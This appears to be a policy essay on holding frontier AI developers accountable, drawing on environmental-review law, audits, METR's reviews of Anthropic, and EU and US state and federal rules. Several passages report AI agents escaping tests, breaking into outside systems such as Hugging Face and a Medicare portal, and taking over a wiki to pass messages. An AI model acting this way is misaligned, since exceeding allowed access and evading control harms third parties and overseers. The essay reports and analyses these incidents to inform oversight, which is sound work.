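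The Supreme Court explained its limits in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). A company wanted to build a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service predicted that the resort could reduce the area's mule deer by up to 15 percent, while the state's game department feared a loss of half. The Service decided to issue a permit, and local groups sued. An appeals court ruled that the Service needed a complete plan for limiting the harm and an analysis of the worst case.

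The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". A court can send a study back if the agency ignored an important effect, but it can't stop the agency from deciding that the project is worth the damage. The Court added that the Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose all the deer.

A rule like this keeps the court from taking over the decision, which appeals to anyone who worries about judges running AI companies, but it is weak protection against catastrophe. A developer bound only by the *Robertson* rule could publish a careful estimate that its training run had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, answer the comments, and start the run. For dangers on that scale, a duty to assess the risk must be combined with a limit on it.

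The regulations in the case had once required a worst-case analysis when information was missing, which invited endless speculation. In 1986 the White House's environmental council replaced this with a duty to discuss catastrophic effects, even unlikely ones, if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. The council withdrew its regulations in 2025, but the evidence test would still be worth copying because it could help separate serious warnings about a training run from guesswork.

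### Delay, and the Supreme Court's answer

Critics of environmental review usually complain that it takes too long. The same council reported in 2020 that full statements completed between 2010 and 2018 had taken four and a half years on average. Opponents who can't win in court may still win by waiting until investors lose patience. Nobody ever built the Methow Valley resort, although the Supreme Court had ruled in favour of the permit. A procedure can therefore stop a project even when it formally leaves the choice to the agency.

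Supporters can reply that few projects go through the full process. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that fewer than 1 percent of reviews required a full statement, and about 95 percent of projects fell into categories exempt from detailed study. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline for full statements, though agencies can extend it.

The Supreme Court went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after a study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeal court overturned the approval because the board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, telling judges to defer substantially to agencies on what to study and in how much detail. Agencies do not have to assess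 the effects of separate projects, and a flaw in the study does not necessarily cancel the approval.

Both parts of the ruling would cause problems if lawmakers applied them to AI. The board was a public body with no stake in the railway, which gave courts some reason to trust its judgement about what to study. A developer that assesses its own training run knows the subject well but stands to gain from a favourable answer, so it deserves less deference. If a developer could also treat other people's use of its model as a separate matter, as the board could treat drilling, its assessment could leave out terrorism and fraud, which are among the main reasons for having one.

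### Where a training run differs from a railway

The Act applies to federal agencies, and the railway came under it because the railway needed federal approval. No US law requires a company to get permission to train a model, so there is no official decision for a review to inform. A new data centre may need permits, but the resulting review would cover matters such as water and power lines, not what the model might do.

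Secrecy is harder to fix. A railway's route is public, and anyone can survey the wildlife along it, but a full description of a training run would help competitors, and test results on dangerous abilities could help criminals. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1981, when residents of Hawaii wanted an environmental study of a navy site that could hold nuclear weapons. The navy could neither confirm nor deny plans to store them there. The Court concluded that the navy might have to prepare a study for its own use but did not have to publish it, and that judges could not check whether it had complied. An AI developer's assessment could also go unchecked unless an outsider had the clearance and expertise to read it.

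Even the two-year deadline is too long for companies that release new models several times a year. By the time a court had ruled on the assessment, the developer would probably have replaced the model. A review of perhaps a few weeks might work if the developer had already run the tests and kept the records. But an outside group would then have very little time to find experts, read the material and write a useful objection, so such a short review would favour the developer.

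A training run is in some ways easier to reverse than a railway. The developer can pause it, test the partly trained model, and delete the result if it is dangerous. The most useful evidence appears during training, when the developer can still act on it, so reviewing the run in stages would make more sense than doing a single study before the start. People would have a fresh chance to object before training continues and again before release. But once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recover copies that others have made. Waiting until release can also be too late, because the agent that entered the Medicare portal was still inside OpenAI's own training and evaluation process.

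## Challenges from the public, staff and outside reviewers

Much of the evidence that would help outsiders question a training run exists only inside the company. Employees and directors can see some of it, and a few developers now show parts of it to invited reviewers. The public sees far less, although several companies have asked for its views. All these groups can press a developer to explain or reconsider its decisions, but only the directors can order it to stop.

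| Channel | Who can raise a challenge | What they can see | Must the company reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-input exercise | People the company recruits | Questions and sample answers the company chooses | No |
| Governing body | Directors or trustees | Potentially everything, if managers are open with them | In practice yes, because the body can replace people |
| Staff dissent | Employees | Their own work and whatever colleagues share | No |
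| Outside review | Reviewers with an agreement | Whatever the agreement allows | No, but the reviewers may publish |
| Flaw report | Usually anyone | The public product | Only if the company has promised to |

### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. The participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. Anthropic turned the most widely supported rules into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own, but the public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it was less biased than one trained on Anthropic's rules and about as capable.

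The following March, Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial model Claude 3. But Anthropic kept control of the agenda. The organisers removed proposals they considered irrelevant or impractical, and a participant who thought Anthropic shouldn't train a larger model at all couldn't put that to a vote that would affect the decision.

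In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of consulting the public. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers from its models, and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how the models should behave. It rewrote some passages where people disagreed with the document, and explained why it had not adopted other changes. These explanations are the closest thing to a reply that participants in these exercises have received, though OpenAI chose both the prompts and which changes to make.

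A company could give the public some of this control and still make the final decision. For example, it could let participants write a third of the questions, and it could promise beforehand to publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting any proposal that 60 percent of them supported.

### Boards and trustees

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him because the nonprofit they ran controlled the company. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered the employees jobs. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

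OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the company's summary, the directors had acted within their discretion, but quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. A benefits office that stopped somebody's payments this way would probably lose in court. A hearing might not have changed the directors' minds, but it would have given them a record and reasons to show the staff, who had to decide within a weekend whom to believe.

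Anthropic's arrangement is more elaborate. Its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board and may not directly own the company's stock. The trust's power has no end date, though amendments could change it. The seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the vote on almost all other matters through a single special share. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days.

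The power to appoint directors is closer to control over the company than to a way of challenging its decisions. Trustees who disliked a planned training run could, without first finding an error, elect directors who would replace the chief executive with someone who would cancel it. But the trustees are a poor channel for other people's objections, because outsiders can write to them but have no right to an answer. So far the trust has mostly used its power to fill seats, for example by appointing the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. OpenAI's experience suggests that using that power against a popular chief executive would be much harder than the legal documents imply.

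### Employees who object

Employees know more than outsiders about what a company is doing, but speaking up can cost them money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on AI companies to allow open criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. Laws such as California's SB 53 now protect some staff who speak up.

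The largest recent letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", because they were worried about AI systems designing their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. They did not really challenge their employers. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, partly because any that did so alone would lose ground to less careful rivals.

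No company had to reply to the letter, but OpenAI did. Its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to the necessary tools. This committed it to very little. Three weeks later it went further, saying it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. But X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) links that decision to an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Amodei published an essay that called for a slowdown and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The letter may have contributed to this, but Amodei had signed it, so he may have been acting on a view he already held.

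Staff can also address their own employers. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Such letters can change company policy, though the change may not last. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in 2025.

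Employees have the most influence when a company can't replace them, and they can use it for whatever they want. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used their influence over the directors to restore the chief executive, and many of them had a large financial stake in the outcome.

### How much an audit can establish

Unlike staff, outside reviewers don't risk their jobs by challenging a company, but they can examine only what it lets them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ in how much of the company auditors examine and how much they have to take on trust.

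At AI Assurance Level 1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level, the best that current practice offers, as the baseline for frontier AI. They recommend Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the whole organisation. Auditors at Level 3 would take still less for granted, and at Level 4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

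Suppose a developer says its monitoring software catches 95 percent of attempts by its AI agents to break rules. An auditor at Level 1 might repeat the test on one model, using examples the developer supplied. At Level 2 the auditor might choose new examples, read the original logs and interview the staff who respond to alarms. That could reveal that the software works well but nobody looks at the alarms at weekends. Only at Level 4 could the auditor be sure that the developer wasn't also running another model with no monitoring.

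The scale is useful mainly because it stops a company from presenting a light review as a thorough one. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts they depend on change, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days. Their many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI models, so some of them would gain from a larger market for audits. They also ask for checks on auditors, including a body that could withdraw their accreditation.

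### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and its reviews of Anthropic show how outside review works in practice. Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, including through misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they can hide, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from more limited kinds of misalignment.

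On 20 October 2026, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had been low in July. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

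This reason for agreeing depends on what the model can't yet do, so it gets weaker as models become more capable. Anyone who quotes METR as agreeing that the risk was low should therefore also mention the reason and the date.

METR's reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could publish this conclusion, but readers can't check it against the examples. Anthropic decided what the public could see, whereas a data-protection authority or court decides what an applicant may see when a European credit bureau claims secrecy.

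The terms of the review also favoured the company. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or stopped its publication. It did neither, and METR made minor changes in response to comments but kept all its conclusions. Reviewers who work from one document written by the company can find gaps in its argument, but they can't easily find facts the company left out or never noticed.

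### More access, and more redactions

Five days before METR published the review, Anthropic announced that it was giving evaluators deeper access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions. According to Sizov's Ukrainian report on the agreement (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

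Two publications in November tested how much outsiders would learn from closer access. The nonprofit METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the categories it had described in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

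Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. A detailed account of how a company speeds up AI research could help its rivals do the same, which would make everyone's training runs harder to control. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR could see more because it had closer access, but this arrangement left the public with less to check. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, which would at least let someone with power over the company compare the conclusions with the evidence.

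In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed. The review also came almost four months after 15 July. Reviewers need to deliver a warning within weeks if it is supposed to prompt extra care before the next training run.

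### Reports from people outside the company

Anyone with an account can look for faults in a public model. Some developers pay for reports of particular faults. In 2024, for example, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for methods that reliably bypassed its safeguards. These programmes are useful, but the company decides which faults it will pay for.

In 2023, researchers found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it eventually began to print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing, as is customary in computer security. The deadline gave OpenAI time to respond but no power to keep the fault secret. Soon after publication, ChatGPT began to flag such requests as possible violations of its terms of use. This made the attack harder, but it also meant that researchers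 risked breaking the terms if they tested whether the problem was fixed.

Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which would protect good-faith researchers from legal action or exclusion if they followed accepted practices. The protection needs limits. It should cover a researcher who gets a model to describe how to make a pathogen and reports it, but it should not cover posting the instructions.

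Incidents often come to light because a victim or tester notices them. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that, in another case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public. The wiki's users could have found strange edits, but they would have struggled to work out whose software had made them.

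The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic responded 80 days later with its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published alongside an independent one. The institute also bore some responsibility, because it had deliberately given the model internet access. It has since stopped doing this as standard practice.

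### Dependence, secrecy and capture

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding, through another organisation, to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would not count as independent. METR has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can end its access at any time.

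The complaint about numbers is hard to dismiss. After learning of four cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for more. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them. If METR's six researchers each read 100 flagged records every day, they would need about 42 years to finish. Anthropic used Claude to read them. Reviewers can take samples and use their own AI tools, but in practice they will have to rely on much of the company's work.

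Anthropic's ability to end the reviewers' access matters even more. Anthropic has promised to let them in, so removing them would be embarrassing, which gives them some protection. But Anthropic would find that embarrassment easiest to accept when the reviewers were about to publish something worse. Amodei's September essay used bank supervision as a precedent, but a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

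It is harder to tell whether friendship has influenced METR's findings. Its published criticism is blunt, and a captured reviewer would have little reason to call a company's central argument far from adequate. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in its reviews of March, May, October and November 2026, which we would expect if the risk was low, but also if the reviewers were reluctant to disagree. METR could make its judgement easier to trust by stating beforehand what evidence would change it. A second reviewer with different ties would also help. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture, but Accenture is its business partner and so has a different kind of conflict.

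Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, use standard contracts so that companies can't seek out a lenient reviewer, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want auditors to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. These measures would address conflicts involving money and careers better than those involving friendships. The field is small, and many of the people competent to examine a frontier model have worked with those who built it.

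The best argument for outside review in its present form is that it has already changed what Anthropic does. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that AI posed very little risk of automating research and causing a catastrophe. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained the fourth break-in, from January. METR hadn't found the break-in, but Anthropic might not have looked at those records again if nobody had asked for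 them.

Critics without any access can also get results. In October the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published nine complaints about Anthropic, and Amodei replied at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the exchange. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled three of the matters better. One was a letter to Congress that blamed Claude's break-ins on a misconfigured test, an explanation Anthropic later walked back. Another was a leaked draft bill that would have overridden some state laws. But he defended the company's spending on computing power as ordinary business. Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to slow down or stop by itself if it couldn't show that the risks were under control, and he defended that decision as necessary flexibility.

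## Challenges through regulators and courts

Calvin got answers because Amodei chose to give them. A regulator can demand answers. In the European Union and a few American states, outsiders now have formal ways to report a developer to a regulator, but they mostly can't make the regulator act.

### Complaints and alerts under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover any frontier developer that offers its models in the EU. Developers must document each model, give information to the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For the most advanced models, they must also test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks (risks of harm on a very large scale), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

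*Article 89* lets downstream providers (companies that build an AI system on a general-purpose model) complain that the model's developer has broken the rules. A complaint must identify the provisions concerned and give reasons. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) adds that complainants must give their names, though the Commission handles complaints in confidence.

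The bank whose general-purpose model mistook an applicant's payments to her sister for gambling would probably count as a downstream provider if it had built the model into its own lending software. It could then complain under Article 89 that the developer had told it too little about the model's limitations. It couldn't complain merely that the model reads bank statements badly, because the rules for models set no standard for that. The bank might also hesitate to put its name to a complaint about a supplier it depends on. The applicant herself can't complain under Article 89.

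The other formal route belongs to a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send the AI Office an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (European Commission, *Article 90*). Suspicion is a low standard, like the one Huang and Grote proposed for triggering the reopening of a loan decision.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 members and requires a majority of them to issue an alert, so a full panel would need 31 votes. A minority of experts could therefore have well-founded concerns but be unable to raise a formal alert. If the experts want a company's internal documents before issuing an alert, a third of the panel must support the request, and the AI Office can refuse it. Once the panel issues an alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether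 to use its powers or close the alert.

Outside groups can't demand an alert, but they may be able to take part in a hearing. If three panel members ask, the chair can have one organised to gather evidence from interested parties, and the Commission must publish its conclusions. A patients' association or a group of security researchers could use the hearing to put a concern on record.

### What the Commission can do about a model

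The Commission's powers over developers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, test a model, require corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

The EU's rules on testing are stronger than anything METR has negotiated. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask a company for source code, model weights and any level of access its own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging so that the company can't see which tests the evaluators run. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12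 months. Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, but would risk a fine for refusing the Commission.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission require a developer to comply with the rules after an investigation. The Commission can also require measures to reduce a risk if its tests have raised "serious and substantiated concern", or require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Any measure must be necessary and appropriate, but the article sets no separate test for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. A developer threatened with a recall would probably argue that it should require stronger evidence than a new safeguard, and a court might well agree.

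If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market even before opening formal proceedings. It can do this on a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning a finding that looks sound on first examination, before the developer has fully answered it.

These powers cover only the EU market. The Commission can keep a model from European customers, but that does not stop the developer from using it internally or training a more capable one in Texas. The Commission might influence such choices indirectly by requiring a developer to reduce risks before selling its next model in Europe. A developer that cared more about speed than about European sales could leave the market instead.

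### Who gets a hearing

The procedure protects the accused developer well. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The developer receives the documents the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file unredacted, except for the Commission's internal papers. The EU's Court of Justice can then review the decision.

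A downstream company has far fewer procedural rights than the developer. If its complaint led to proceedings and the Commission wants to drop them, the Commission must first let the company comment. The procedure gives no similar right to a complainant whose case the AI Office never opens. The developer can contest a decision against it at length, which makes sense because it faces a fine of €1.2 billion, but people worried about its model can do little about a decision not to act.

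### Complaints about chatbots

Ordinary people have a better route for challenging a finished product than for challenging the model inside it. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a public authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT is one such system. The AI Office can use its powers over these systems after a complaint from the public.

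The distinction between models and systems determines what people can complain about. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. A woman whose photograph a chatbot had altered in this way could complain to the AI Office. But if she were worried that the chatbot's underlying model could help someone design a pathogen, she would have no formal right to complain under Article 89 and could only write to the Commission.

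A national regulator can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must then say within four months whether it will act, and explain why if it won't. An individual complaint triggers no such deadline, so a campaign group may do better to convince a regulator in one of the 27 EU countries than to write to the AI Office directly.

For these systems, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises, copy records, question staff and order the company to keep data. It can also appoint outside auditors and charge the company for enforcement costs. If a company ignores an order, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €5.5 million a day for the company with €40 billion in annual turnover. But its inspectors can enter premises only in the EU, and most frontier developers do their main work in California.

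The regulation also gives companies safeguards. Before finding a breach, the AI Office must tell the company what measures it is considering. It must also respect the company's right to see the file and get a judge's permission for an inspection where national law requires it. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A company can also end an investigation by offering commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. The AI Office must publish the decision, but the regulation gives the person who complained no part in negotiating the commitments. If the company breaks its commitments or has supplied misleading information, the AI Office can reopen the case.

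### The first questions to developers

The AI Office regards talks with companies as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission, and it kept that approach after August. But it can now compel companies that don't cooperate, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

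*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, asked by a journalist on 11 September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By mid-October the Commission was still seeking information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies about AI agents that broke into outside organisations, including Hugging Face. The AI Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had provided voluntarily were insufficient.

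*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's rules for models apply to developers that have placed a model on the EU market, and a company could argue that an agent in an internal test was not on any market. The Commission could answer that developers of the most advanced models must also assess risks that stem from development. The Commission has the better argument where the company already sells the same model in Europe. The outcome is much less certain for a model the company has never released, and several of the recent incidents happened inside companies before release.

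### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow that framework. When it releases a model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, which partly addresses the secrecy around unreleased models.

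SB 53 gives courts a standard they can apply, but developers write most of it and choose their own limits. If a developer promises in its framework that outsiders will test every model before release and then skips the tests, California's attorney general can sue. If the developer never made that promise, the attorney general may have nothing to enforce. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

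Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents. But the law's definition leaves out much of what happened in the summer of 2026. A model's escape from its developer's control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, while a model's deception of its developer can count without injury if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal probably met neither condition.

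If the incident had counted, the 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI told Services Australia. But OpenAI would have had to tell California, not the agency whose portal its agent had entered. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an early federal draft defined incidents more broadly in one respect, because it did not require actual harm. However, the draft left out models that deceive their developers.

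SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage safety risks. They can report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel. An employee who is punished for reporting can sue and ask the court to stop the retaliation. If she was dismissed, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This division is sensible because she can usually show that she made a report and then lost her job, while the company has the records of why it dismissed her.

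Nobody outside the company has a comparable right. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the safety rules. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in in less than a day, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows. The state is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but private citizens can't sue under the Act. The Act has no whistleblower rules, so employees have to rely on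 New York's general labour law. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and all three states' laws concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### Three bills in Congress

Federal law still has no general regime for frontier models, though a White House group called the SI Force has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups want Congress to go further. In a letter to Senate leaders, they argued that voluntary disclosure reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and that the government should set binding standards and require independent audits (ARI, 2026).

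*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills now before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It required independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The July version would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The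 bill grew out of a longer draft that could have overridden existing state laws for frontier developers too (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte hasn't formally joined it. It sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three. The regulator could still block a dangerous model, but a developer would know less beforehand about what counts as dangerous, and a judge would have fewer criteria for reviewing the decision.

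Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would verify the models. Hashim and colleagues think the approval requirement would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

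The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to that idea. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against others, so an organisation in Hugging Face's position could claim compensation even if nobody at the developer had meant to attack it.

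The draft would also let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. In effect, the government could ban fully automated AI research. Of the three bills, only this one directly addresses the pace of development, a concern of the employees who signed July's open letter. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. For those 18 months, the government would have its most drastic power without most of the evaluations that should inform it.

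### Anthropic's bill, Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could not block a model under the bill unless it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

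In November Amodei published a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. His plan seems to go further than his company's bill because it covers training as well as finished models.

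David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Critics also use it when established companies support rules that keep out competitors. If complying with a law cost every developer $5 million a year, for example, that would be 10 percent of revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue, but 0.05 percent for one with $10 billion. The larger company might welcome the law even if it did nothing for safety.

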